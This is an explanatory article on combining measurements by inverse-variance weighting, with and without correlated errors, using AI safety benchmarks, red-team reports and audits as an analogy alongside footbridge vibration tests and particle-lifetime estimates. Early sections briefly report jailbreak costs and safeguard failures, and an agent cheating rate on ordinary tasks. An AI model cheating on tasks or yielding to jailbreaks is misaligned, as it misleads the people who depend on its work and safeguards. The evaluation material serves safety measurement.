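# Weighting AI safety evaluations by the inverse of their total variance, and what correlated errors do to the result

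## Averages, variances and the three kinds of safety evidence

Inverse-variance weighting is a statistical method for combining measurements of the same thing when some are more precise than others. Each measurement gets a weight proportional to one over its variance, so noisier ones count for less. Physicists and medical statisticians use the method routinely, and structural engineers use a version in which the variance has two parts. People who judge the safety of AI systems have a problem that looks similar, because they need to draw one conclusion from evidence of uneven quality. Applying the method to AI safety is an analogy, not an established practice, and it may fail because safety tests often share their errors.

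The evidence comes in three main forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a stated scoring rule. A red-team report records a search by people or programs for harmful behaviour in a model. An audit is an examination of a system, or of claims about it, by a party other than its developer. Suppose a model refuses 97% of harmful requests on a benchmark, a red team gets past its safeguards in an afternoon, and an outside auditor rates the developer's safety practices as adequate with two reservations. Whoever signs off on the release has to combine these results into one judgement.

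Real tests disagree this sharply even when they are of the same general kind. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a fixed safety leaderboard with a set of newly generated prompts. Five widely used models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3, scored 93% or more on the leaderboard but refused fewer than 70% of the new safety prompts. Evaluators still combine such results. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index that combines four public evaluations with one of its own (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

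### The statistical terms

The target quantity is the number that all the combined sources are supposed to estimate. For an AI model, it might be the rate of harmful answers per 100,000 conversations in deployment. JCGM (2012), the international vocabulary of measurement, uses the word "measurand" for this and gives the example of a steel rod. If the target quantity is the rod's length at 20 °C but the room is at 23 °C, even a perfect reading gives the length at 23 °C and needs a correction.

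Bias is an error that stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. If a kitchen scale always reads 5 grams too high, the average of a thousand weighings will also be 5 grams too high.

Variance measures how much the error changes from one reading to the next. It is the average squared distance of the readings from their mean. A scale that reads 2 grams too high half the time and 2 grams too low the other half has a variance of 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which here is 2 grams. It is easier to picture because it has the same unit as the readings.

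The covariance of two sources whose errors average zero is the average product of those errors. Suppose one scale is off by 2 grams in either direction and a second is off by 1 gram in either direction. If they err independently, the four combinations of high and low are equally common, the products are +2, −2, −2 and +2, and the covariance is zero. If both scales stand on the same unsteady table and always read high or low together, every product is +2 and so is the covariance. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and for the scales on the unsteady table it is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1.

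### Deriving the weights

*Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index* (Mandap, 2026) gives a short derivation for two sources. The paper is about app reviews, but the derivation applies to any pair of measurements.

Call the target quantity θ and the two estimates X₁ and X₂. Each estimate equals θ plus an error that averages zero, and the errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂². A weighted average of the two is

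wX₁ + (1 − w)X₂

The weights add up to one, so this average has no bias whatever value w takes. That leaves only the variance to worry about. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

The weights enter as squares because variance is in squared units: halving an error cuts its variance to a quarter. Plotted against w, this expression is a parabola that opens upward, so it has a single lowest point, where the slope is zero:

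2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² = 0

Solving for w gives

w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each source therefore gets a weight proportional to one over its own variance. Putting this w back into V gives the smallest variance that any weighted average of the two can reach:

V = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

With more than two independent sources, the weights follow the same pattern, as Steinhardt and Jagadeesan show in their forecasting lecture notes, *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*.

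Now take standard deviations of 1 and 2, so that the variances are 1 and 4. The formula gives the first source a weight of 4/5, or 0.8, and the second 0.2. The variance of the result is also 4/5, which makes its standard deviation about 0.89. If the first source puts the harm rate at 10 per 100,000 conversations and the second at 15, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. Other choices of weight do worse:

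| Choice | Weight on source 1 | Weight on source 2 | Variance of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Weights proportional to 1/σ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Weights proportional to 1/σ² | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

The plain average is worse than ignoring the second source, but the exact weights matter less than one might expect. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan lean toward weights nearer to 1/σ in practice because most errors are not independent, though they are unsure this is the right correction. In this example, those weights add only 0.09 to the variance.

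The formula for the variance does not use the two estimates, 10 and 15. If the second source had reported 60 instead of 15, the combined estimate would be 20 and its calculated standard deviation would still be 0.89, although 20 is ten standard deviations from the first source's estimate and twenty from the second's, using each source's own standard deviation. The method assumes that the stated variances already account for any disagreement between the sources. When they plainly do not, at least one of the assumptions behind the calculation is wrong.

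### What the derivation needs

There are four such assumptions: one target quantity, no bias, known variances and uncorrelated errors. When they hold, the result is the best linear unbiased estimate. TU Delft's *Best linear unbiased estimation*, a textbook chapter, explains that "best" means only that no other unbiased weighted sum has a smaller variance. If the errors are also normally distributed, no unbiased estimate of any form has a smaller variance.

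Safety evaluations easily break the requirement of a single target quantity. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the method of drawing out the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and how) and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. The subject of the request also matters. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes one model that took about 5 hours to break on a narrow class of biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The average of the two times would describe neither kind of attack. Published leaderboards do mix different quantities in this way. *SSP-Bench* traces part of the disagreement it found to a safety score that averaged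 seven tests of whether a model refuses with two tests of whether a filter flags the model's output.

The weights depend only on variances, so they do not account for bias. Suppose the more precise source in the worked example is 3 units too low. The combined estimate is then 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units too low on average, but its calculated standard deviation is still 0.89. Collecting more data from that source would reduce its variance and increase its weight, which would move the combined error toward 3 units.

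The derivation also treats the variances as known. Mandap warns that the proofs of optimality do not hold unchanged when the variance estimates come from the same data as the averages. A more basic problem in AI evaluation is that many publications report no variance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

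The example of the two scales shows what happens when errors are wrongly assumed to be uncorrelated. If the errors always move together, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a combined error of 1.2 in one direction or the other. The variance is then 1.44, which is worse than that of the better scale alone. When errors are correlated, the right weights also depend on the covariance.

### What each kind of evidence reports

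A benchmark comes closest to what the formula needs, because it reports an average rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, lists a 5.7% chance of a break within one attempt for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on its test of chemical misuse safeguards. It also lists how often the model cheated on ordinary tasks when working as an agent, which was in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. If a model fails a proportion p of n independent items, the sampling variance of that rate is about p(1 − p)/n. For a 5% failure rate on 520 items, the size of a well-known set of harmful prompts called AdvBench, the standard deviation is about one percentage point.

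Red teaming instead tests whether a determined searcher can find a failure. Searchers change their attacks as they learn, and *EvalSafetyGap* notes that such a search gives no estimate of how common failures are without a sampling model, which describes how the attempts relate to a wider population of attempts. Knowing whether a failure was found may not even distinguish one model from another. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, but the expert effort needed to break them differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

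Some red teams therefore report effort or cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) calculates what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to pay to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It reports that finding one cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. These costs are useful, but a dollar amount like $300 can't be averaged with a percentage like 5.7%.

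A result's label does not always show what kind of evidence it is. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "red-teaming benchmark" of 224 Korean prompts, some written by annotators and others taken from an in-house red-teaming event. Most are conversations that build up to the harmful request over several messages. The developers of A.X K2, a language model, then ran the same prompts on every model and had another model, GPT-5, judge whether each attack succeeded. By that stage the exercise was a benchmark, because it measured a success rate over a fixed set of prompts and no longer involved searching for new attacks.

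An audit ends in an opinion, often with a grade attached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit reports state their scope, conclusions and reasoning, and the conditions under which the conclusions hold. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which express how confident a sceptical outsider can be in the findings. The first level matches the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. JCGM calls a grade of this type an "ordinal quantity", and its examples include a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. Such grades have an order, but differences and ratios between them have no meaning, so a variance, which is calculated from squared differences, has no meaning for them either.

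Assurance levels pose a further difficulty because they describe how far to trust an audit, while the audit's written conclusions describe how safe the system is. In the formula, a level is therefore more like a weight than an estimate. One could start to turn a level into a variance by using what Brundage and colleagues call inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. This would measure how much auditors disagree but miss any mistake they all make.

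### Building a common scale

Kaur puts benchmark and red-teaming results on one scale by measuring them in bits. A result's value in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it shifts the odds between two hypotheses about the model. For example, if a benchmark has 520 prompts and the two candidate harm rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a run with no failures carries 0.375 bits in favour of the lower rate, and a run with exactly one failure carries 0.625 bits in favour of the higher. Bits make the strength of the two results comparable, but they cannot go into the weighted average because they are not estimates of a rate. Kaur leaves the question of how to combine different kinds of evidence to other work.

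Inverse-variance weighting requires each source to be converted into an estimate of the same quantity, with a variance. Even a benchmark score must be converted. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests on a benchmark and at the same rate in deployment, where one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request. The deployment rate is then 5 per 100,000 conversations. If harmful requests are actually twice as common, the rate is 10 per 100,000, and adding benchmark items would not reveal the mistake. Converting a red-team result into a rate requires its sampling model, and converting an audit grade requires a track record that links grades to later harm.

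Each of these conversions adds an error that the sampling variance p(1 − p)/n does not include. Structural engineers found a similar gap between their measurements and what their structural models implied, and they gave it its own variance.

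## A footbridge and a test frame: where the total-variance rule comes from

Engineers often check a structure by measuring how it vibrates and comparing the measurements with a computer model. The measurements can be very precise even when the model is only roughly right. If the weights reflect measurement noise alone, a mode of vibration that the model describes badly can still strongly influence the result.

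### Vibration modes and model tuning

A building or bridge vibrates in a set of patterns called modes. Each mode has a frequency, the number of back-and-forth cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), and a mode shape, which describes how far each part of the structure moves relative to the others. A small three-floor frame that can only move sideways has three modes. In the first and slowest, all three floors sway in the same direction, and the top floor moves furthest. In the second, the top floor moves one way while the bottom floor moves the other. In the third, the middle floor moves against the other two.

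Frequencies are useful because they depend on stiffness, which is hard to measure directly. For a single mass m on a spring of stiffness k,

ω² = k / m

where ω is 2π times the frequency in hertz. A spring that is 10% stiffer has a squared frequency 10% higher and a frequency about 5% higher.

For a real structure, engineers build a finite element model, which divides the structure into many small pieces, each with its own stiffness and mass. A computer calculates the modes of the whole. The starting stiffnesses come from the design drawings and are never exactly right, so engineers attach accelerometers to the structure, extract the frequencies and mode shapes from the recordings, and adjust the model's stiffnesses until its modes resemble the measured ones. Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2021), in *Value of information from vibration-based structural health monitoring*, repeat this over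 the life of a simulated two-span bridge, where falling stiffness indicates damage such as corrosion.

The model usually cannot match every mode at once, so some mismatches have to count for more than others. A common approach is to look for the stiffnesses θ that minimise

w₁(ŷ₁ − m₁(θ))² + w₂(ŷ₂ − m₂(θ))² + …

Here ŷ₁ is the measured squared frequency of the first mode, m₁(θ) is the model's value for it, and w₁ is its weight. The mode shapes add similar terms. If each measurement estimated θ directly, weighting each one by one over its variance would give exactly the inverse-variance average. Choosing the weights is therefore the same problem as before, except that a model now relates the measurements to the target quantity, the stiffness.

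### How the two variances add up

Sedehi, Papadimitriou and Katafygiotis (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Finite Element Models using Modal Statistical Information*, derive the weights from two statements about each mode. For one squared frequency in one test, the statements are

ŷ = y + e

y = m(θ) + d

The first line means the value extracted from the recording equals the structure's actual value, y, plus an identification error, e. The second means the actual value equals the model's value plus a mismatch, d. Sedehi and colleagues assume both errors are normally distributed with an average of zero. The identification variance, σ̂², comes from the recording, and a longer or less noisy recording makes it smaller. The prediction variance, σ², describes how badly the model matches that mode, and Sedehi and colleagues estimate it from all the tests together.

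Nobody knows the actual value y, so the next step is to remove it. Statisticians call this "integrating out" y: they average over every value it could have, giving more weight to the more probable ones. With two normal distributions, the answer is the same as substituting the second line into the first:

ŷ = m(θ) + d + e

If d and e are independent, their variances add, so the measured value is normally distributed around the model's value with total variance σ̂² + σ².

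The best stiffnesses are those that make the measurements most probable. For a normal distribution, this means minimising the squared error divided by its variance:

(ŷ − m(θ))² / (σ̂² + σ²)

The weight on each mode is therefore 1/(σ̂² + σ²). For many modes and mode shapes at once, covariance matrices replace the single variances and the weight becomes (Σ̂ + Σ)⁻¹. Sedehi and colleagues also include the logarithm of the total variance in the expression they minimise. Without it, a very large σ² could make every error look negligible.

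Two older schemes each used half of this formula. Au and Zhang weighted by the identification variance alone, which is correct if the model matches the structure perfectly, so that σ² is zero. Christodoulou and Papadimitriou weighted by the size of the remaining mismatch alone, which is correct if the measurements are perfect and σ̂² is zero. Sedehi and colleagues point out that both are special cases of their rule. Goller, Beck and Schuëller took a coarser approach in *Evidence-Based Identification of Weighting Factors in Bayesian Model Updating Using Modal Data* (2011), choosing a single ratio between the weight on all the frequencies and the weight on all the mode shapes. Other engineers picked a number for the error. According to Kamariotis and colleagues, most published work does not properly justify that choice.

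Sedehi and colleagues first tried their method on a simulated two-storey frame, using three data sets with slightly different stiffnesses. It recovered the true stiffnesses almost exactly, and a statistical comparison gave strong support for it over the scheme of Goller and colleagues. However, the model they used to analyse the frame was identical to it apart from the stiffnesses, so the true prediction variance was zero. The experiments on real structures are a better test of the new term.

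### The three-storey frame

The first real structure was a small three-storey frame on a shaking table. Sedehi and colleagues shook its base in 19 tests of 120 seconds each, with the same temperature, type of shaking and base fixing each time. They measured the first mode at 4.245 Hz, with an identification standard deviation of 0.0032 Hz. The tuned model's frequency for that mode was 4.368 Hz, so the mismatch was about 40 times the identification standard deviation.

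Their tables give a total standard deviation of 0.3174 Hz for this mode, nearly 100 times the identification figure. Because weights depend on the square of the standard deviation, ignoring the prediction variance would make the weight on this mode about 10,000 times too large.

That factor is probably an overestimate. The fitted mismatch for the first mode is 5.96% of the squared frequency, which corresponds to about 0.127 Hz and would make the factor about 1,600. The published total standard deviation for the third mode also looks wrong. It is 0.00007 Hz, smaller than the identification standard deviation of 0.0011 Hz, but a total variance cannot be smaller than one of its parts. With either factor, an engineer who used the identification variance alone would trust the first mode far too much.

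Similarly, when Sedehi and colleagues estimated each storey's stiffness separately for each test, the estimates varied between tests by 50 to 80 times the identification standard deviation. An earlier paper on extracting modes from recordings, *Hierarchical Bayesian Operational Modal Analysis* (2019), had also warned that variation caused by modelling errors could be the dominant uncertainty.

### The Hong Kong footbridge

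The second structure was a cable-supported footbridge at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. On a cloudy afternoon in March 2019, six wireless sensors on the deck made 19 recordings of five minutes each while people used the bridge. The finite element model had three adjustable stiffnesses: one for the steel girders, columns and bracing, one for the cables and one for the concrete deck.

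Again, the results varied between recordings by much more than the identification uncertainty. The ratio of the two standard deviations was about 6 for the deck, 36 for the cables and 340 for the steel. Sedehi and colleagues attribute the variation to modelling errors because the environmental conditions hardly changed, although the number of people on the bridge may have.

The model matched the first two modes badly. It predicted 4.680 Hz for the first, which was measured at 3.848 Hz, and 11.043 Hz for the second, which was measured at 10.215 Hz. It matched the third and fourth modes almost perfectly.

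It is natural to read the prediction variance as a measure of how much the mismatch varies between recordings. A calculation that is not in the paper, but uses its published figures, shows that for the first mode it measures something else. The model's squared frequency is too high by

(4.680² − 3.848²) / 3.848² ≈ 0.479

The square of 0.479 is about 0.229, and the fitted prediction variance for this mode, on the same relative scale, is 0.2299. The average offset therefore accounts for nearly all of the "variance", leaving almost nothing for differences between recordings. The same calculation for the second mode gives 0.0284, and the fitted value is 0.0285.

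The heading of the published table calls these fitted values standard deviations, but for the frequencies they must be variances. A standard deviation measured from zero can't be smaller than the average offset, and 0.2299 is less than half of it. In the corresponding table for the test frame, the heading is correct. The frame's first mode has an offset of 0.0589 and a fitted standard deviation of 0.0596, so a constant offset explains about 98% of that variance as well. For the second mode, the offset explains only a little over a third of the variance.

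This happens because the method estimates σ² as the average squared mismatch over all the tests, assuming that the mismatch averages zero. By that formula, the kitchen scale that always reads 5 grams too high would have a variance of 25. The footbridge model has the same kind of bias in its first mode, and the method counts that bias as variance.

Treating the bias as independent from one recording to the next makes the average of the recordings look far more certain than it is. If the 19 mismatches were independent, averaging them would divide the variance by 19, and the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.11. But the actual offset would still be 0.48, more than four times as large.

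### Where the weight goes

The modes that match well have the opposite problem, because their fitted prediction variances are so close to zero that the total-variance rule gives them practically all of the weight among the frequencies. The table compares the rule with the two older schemes, using the published figures for the footbridge. Each weight applies to the relative error in a mode's squared frequency.

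| Mode | Measured (Hz) | Modelled (Hz) | Fitted prediction variance | Share of weight: identification variance only | Share of weight: prediction variance only | Share of weight: total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.848 | 4.680 | 0.2299 | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 10.215 | 11.043 | 0.0285 | 21% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 11.724 | 11.724 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 20% | over 99.9% | 36% |
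| 4 | 20.053 | 20.053 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 59% | under 0.1% | 64% |

These shares are approximate, and in practice each scheme would also lead to a different fit. Even so, the table shows an advantage of adding the variances. Weighting by the mismatch alone would give nearly all the weight to the third mode because its fitted mismatch happens to be tiny. Adding the identification variance prevents this by limiting how precise any mode can appear.

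The total-variance rule still leaves the first two modes with less than a millionth of the weight between them. That is reasonable if the model describes the third and fourth modes well and the first two badly. But the fitting procedure may have produced some of this pattern. It alternates between adjusting the stiffnesses and re-estimating the prediction variances. A mode that fits slightly better gets a smaller variance and more weight, which makes it fit better still in the next round. With three stiffnesses to adjust, the model may have had enough freedom to match two frequencies almost exactly. Its close agreement with the third and fourth modes is therefore weak evidence that it describes them accurately.

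### Are the errors independent?

Sedehi and colleagues assume the mismatches are independent from one test to the next. They also ignore correlations between different modes, and between the frequency and the shape of the same mode. They acknowledge that independence "might not be physically correct" but say that assuming it keeps the model simple and avoids overfitting.

They do check one part of the assumption. Using the first test of the frame, they calculate the correlation between the errors in each frequency and the errors in the matching mode shape. Every coefficient is below 0.00001 in magnitude. But the check covers only identification errors, which come from noise in the recording, and not the mismatch d, which was by far the larger error in the frame's first mode and in the footbridge's first two. A single flaw in a finite element model, such as a support that is too rigid, can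 affect several modes in every recording. The footbridge model's first and second frequencies are both too high.

The usual assumption in this field has long been that prediction errors are independent. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics*, trace this way of tuning models to work by Beck and Katafygiotis in the 1990s. Koune, Rozsas and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian system identification for structures considering spatial and temporal correlation*, wrote that most studies still treat prediction errors as uncorrelated. *Bayesian Structural Identification using Gaussian Process Discrepancy Models* (2022) calls the assumption too strong in most practical cases.

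Goulet and Smith (2013), in *Structural identification with systematic errors and unknown uncertainty dependencies*, simulated a beam fixed to a wall by a slightly flexible joint, then estimated the stiffness of the beam's material with a model in which the joint was perfectly rigid. They allowed for a modelling error large enough to cover the real one at each measurement point, but treated the errors at different points as independent. The result was acceptable with one or two measurements, but with 10 or 50 the calculated range became narrower and excluded the true stiffness. This happened because they treated each new measurement as independent evidence when it contained the same error from the joint.

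Goulet and Smith propose a more cautious method. They reject any stiffness whose predictions fall outside a set error range at any measurement point, and keep the rest. The method does not require knowing how the errors are related. In this example, the remaining range always included the true stiffness, but it grew wider as they added measurements. When they left the modelling error out of the calculation, the method gave a wrong answer with one or two measurements. With 10 or more, it rejected every possible stiffness, which at least showed that something was wrong with the model.

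Correlation between errors can make a result less certain, but *On prediction error correlation in Bayesian model updating* (Simoen, Papadimitriou and Lombaert, 2013) showed that it can also make the result more precise. If two errors always move together by the same amount, subtracting one measurement from the other cancels them, and the difference can still carry information about the stiffness. Assuming independence can therefore overstate or understate the uncertainty, depending on the pattern of the correlation and on how each measurement responds to the quantity of interest.

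Simoen and colleagues also simulated a damaged six-metre concrete beam with a detailed three-dimensional model, then fitted a simpler model to the results. When they assumed independent errors, the uncertainty kept falling as they increased the number of sensors from 6 to 151. It levelled off when they used the correlation pattern that best explained the data, because closely spaced sensors provided much of the same information. However, they allowed for correlation only within each mode shape and treated the frequency errors of different modes as independent.

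Koune and colleagues found similar evidence in stress measurements from controlled load tests on a real steel road bridge with two main girders. They compared several descriptions of the prediction errors and found decisive evidence for correlated errors. By "decisive" they mean that the data are over 100 times more probable under one description than under another.

Researchers have also studied correlation over time. Kamariotis and colleagues note that data sets from different times are typically not independent, and suggest a hierarchical model, which lets the structure's properties vary from one data set to the next. Sedehi and colleagues use such a model, but an offset shared by every recording remains in the mismatch. *Sequential Bayesian diagnosis and prognosis of structural deterioration from measured structural responses* (2026) presents a newer framework for monitoring damage that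 does not require prediction errors to be independent across times or types of measurement. Engineers who use it still have to specify how those errors are related.

### The two variances in a safety evaluation

The same two lines can describe a test of an AI model. Suppose the target quantity is the rate of harmful answers in deployment. The conversion from that rate to the benchmark score it implies then takes the place of the finite element model.

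The identification variance then covers sampling and grading noise. A benchmark has a limited number of items, the model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and graders may be inconsistent. Adding items, runs or graders reduces this noise.

The prediction variance covers the gap between the test and deployed behaviour. For example, real users may phrase harmful requests differently from the people who wrote the benchmark, or the deployed product may have filters that the tested model lacked. The prediction variance also includes the error from a grader who misses the same kind of harm every time, because repeating the grading would not reveal the mistake.

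The mismatch with deployment can matter much more than the number of test items. The sampling standard deviation for a 5% failure rate on 520 items was about one percentage point. If the mismatch has a standard deviation of four points, the total variance is 1 + 16 = 17, and a weight based on sampling noise alone would be 17 times too large. Ten times as many items would cut the sampling variance to 0.1 but the total only to 16.1.

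The figure of four points is invented, and a real one would be hard to obtain. Running the same benchmark 19 times on one model would show how noisy the score is, but not how far it is from deployed behaviour. To estimate that gap, evaluators would need a set of models with both benchmark scores and measured rates of harm in deployment. If the scores were consistently too low, evaluators should correct them, since a larger variance would only reduce their weight.

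Disagreement between tests can substitute for the missing deployment data, much as medical statisticians estimate an extra variance from differences between trials. But it reflects only the errors that differ from test to test. Two benchmarks written from the same list of harms will both miss whatever the list leaves out, and they may still agree closely. Giving each benchmark its own prediction variance does not account for this shared error, which also affects how much weight each should get.

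## Particle lifetimes: the correct weights when errors are correlated

Particle physicists often have several estimates of one quantity with correlated errors. They combine the estimates using weights that depend on the variance of each error and the covariance of each pair of errors. The method dates from the 1930s. Lyons, Gibaut and Clifford (1988) introduced it to particle physics in *How to combine correlated estimates of a single physical quantity*, with a worked example on the lifetime of a short-lived particle. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, calls it the most popular approximate way to combine results.

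### Four lifetimes from one experiment

The particle was the charged D meson, which contains a charm quark and decays after about a trillionth of a second. Pictures from a bubble chamber at CERN showed D mesons forming, travelling a short distance and breaking up into other particles. Lyons and colleagues estimated the average lifetime from these events in four ways. The table gives their results in units of 10⁻¹³ seconds and the weight each method would get with and without the correlations.

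| Method | What it uses | Estimate | Standard deviation | Weight if errors were independent | Minimum-variance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full identification | Distance and momentum, for decays with no missing particles | 9.5 | 1.66 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Transverse length | Distance from the decay point to the beam line | 11.9 | 1.29 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Impact parameter | How far the decay tracks, traced backwards, miss the point of production | 11.1 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
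| Momentum estimator | Distance and a momentum scaled up to allow for missing particles | 8.9 | 1.71 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The methods used many of the same decays, so a D meson that lived unusually long raised every estimate that included it. Lyons and colleagues found the covariances by simulating the experiment 100 times, with the same overlap between the samples, and applying all four methods to each simulated data set. In their final covariance matrix, the correlations between methods range from 0.36 to 0.60.

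The simulations covered only random errors. Each method also relied on other information, such as the average sideways momentum of D mesons, and a mistake in that information would bias the result. Lyons and colleagues allowed for this by increasing the variances, much as the structural engineers added a prediction variance. The impact parameter method's variance rose most, from 1.06 to 2.12. A recalculation from their published matrices without the increases gives the impact parameter method about 75% of the weight and the momentum estimator −11%.

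They left the covariances unchanged, which assumes that the added errors are independent between methods. They acknowledged that this is not quite true, because uncertainty about how D mesons decay, for example, affects both the impact parameter and the momentum estimator.

The combined lifetime was 11.2 ± 1.1. The *BLUE Example* in the documentation for the software package EFTfitter.jl repeats the calculation and gets the same weights. It gives the uncertainty as 1.286, but that is the variance. The uncertainty is its square root, 1.13.

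If Lyons and colleagues had treated the errors as independent, they would have reported 10.6 ± 0.75. Given their covariance matrix, the true standard deviation of that average is 1.16, which is close to the best possible 1.13, so the wrong weights would have done little harm. The serious mistake would have been stating an uncertainty about a third too small.

Ignoring the correlations would also have hidden some disagreement, because estimates that share data should agree more closely than independent ones. With the correlations included, Lyons and colleagues found about a 12% chance of a spread at least as large as the one they saw. If the estimates are treated as independent, that chance rises to 46%.

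### The minimum-variance weights

The general formula for the weights is

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

Here Σ is the full covariance matrix of the sources, with their total variances on the diagonal, Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and 1 is a column of ones. The numerator gives the relative weights, and the denominator scales them to add up to one. The variance of the result is 1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1).

The formula comes from minimising the variance of a weighted average, wᵀΣw, with weights that sum to one. At the minimum, every source's error has the same covariance with the error of the average, because otherwise moving a little weight from a source with higher covariance to one with lower covariance would reduce the variance. In the lifetime example, this covariance is 1.286 for all four methods, which is also the variance of the weighted average.

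For two sources with correlation ρ, the weight on source 2 is

w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and source 1 gets the rest. When ρ is zero, this is the ordinary inverse-variance weight.

The table shows how the earlier example, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and estimates of 10 and 15, changes as the correlation rises. The last column uses the weights for independent errors, 0.8 and 0.2, throughout.

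| Correlation | Best weight on the weaker source | Combined estimate | Variance with the best weights | True variance with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 8.3 | 0.80 | 1.31 |

Someone who assumes independence reports a variance of 0.80 in all three cases. The true variance of their average is 0.8 + 0.64ρ, where ρ is the correlation. When ρ is above 0.3125, this variance exceeds 1 and the average is worse than the better source alone.

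The best weight on the weaker source reaches zero at a correlation of 0.5, which is σ₁/σ₂. Lyons and colleagues explain this with a case where the weaker source is a copy of the better one with independent noise added, so it contains nothing new and should get no weight. If the better source has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, the copy's variance is 4, its covariance with the original is 1, and the correlation is 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5.

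### Why a weight can be negative

At a correlation of 0.8 the combined estimate is 8.3, lower than both 10 and 15. The two kitchen scales on the unsteady table, off by 1 gram and 2 grams in the same direction, show how such a result can be correct. For an object that weighs W grams, the readings are either W + 1 and W + 2 or W − 1 and W − 2. Doubling the better scale's reading and subtracting the other's, which means using weights of 2 and −1, gives W exactly in both cases.

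The worse scale is useful here because it responds more strongly to the shared error. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, interpret negative weights the same way. When the correlation is high, the weaker measurement helps by revealing an error that also affects the better one.

If the correlation is 0.8 rather than 1, the errors only partly cancel. When the better source is 1 unit too high, the weaker source is on average 1.6 units too high, so the truth is likely to lie on the side of the better estimate away from the weaker one. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, simulated five million pairs of estimates with standard deviations of 0.85 and 1.15. The true value fell between the two estimates half the time when the errors were independent, but only about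 14% of the time at a correlation of 0.9. Nisius concludes that any method designed to keep the combined estimate between the two original estimates is "wrong by construction".

That argument requires a reliable value for the correlation. In the example with estimates of 10 and 15, a correlation of 0.7 gives a combined estimate of 9.1, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 7.1. Someone who assumes a correlation of 0.8 when it is really 0.5 will report a variance of 0.80, but the true variance of their average is 1.33. This error is about as large as the one from ignoring a correlation of 0.8.

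Sources of similar quality can produce even more extreme weights. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.99, the weights are about 3.8 and −2.8. A bias of 1 unit in the weaker source would shift the result by 2.8 units in the opposite direction. Lyons and colleagues warn that large weights of opposite sign can push the answer far from the truth if the covariance matrix is slightly wrong or a measurement is slightly biased.

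### Peelle's puzzle

A well-known puzzle in nuclear and particle physics has the same structure. Two measurements give 1.00 and 1.50, each with an independent error of 10% and a fully shared error of 20%. The correlation between their total errors is therefore 0.8. The formula gives a combined value of 0.88 ± 0.22, which is below both measurements.

Nisius argues that the fault is mainly in the inputs. Given the stated uncertainties and correlation, two results would differ this much only about 1.5% of the time. Barely compatible results will give an odd answer under any method, and the right response is to find out why they disagree.

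The answer to the puzzle also depends on whether the errors are percentages of the measured values or of the true value. If they are percentages of the true value, both measurements have the same uncertainty even though one came out higher, so the weights are equal and the answer is 1.25 ± 0.27. The choice hardly matters for measurements that agree well. When Nisius recalculated the mass of the top quark from data at the Tevatron, an American collider, the result changed only from 173.21 to 173.26 GeV, far less than its uncertainty of about 0.9 GeV.

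### The effective number of sources

Correlation also limits what can be gained by adding more sources. Suppose there are n equally good sources, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The best weights are then all 1/n. The variance of the average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

V = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If m independent sources gave the same precision, V would equal σ²/m. Solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

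m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 5 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
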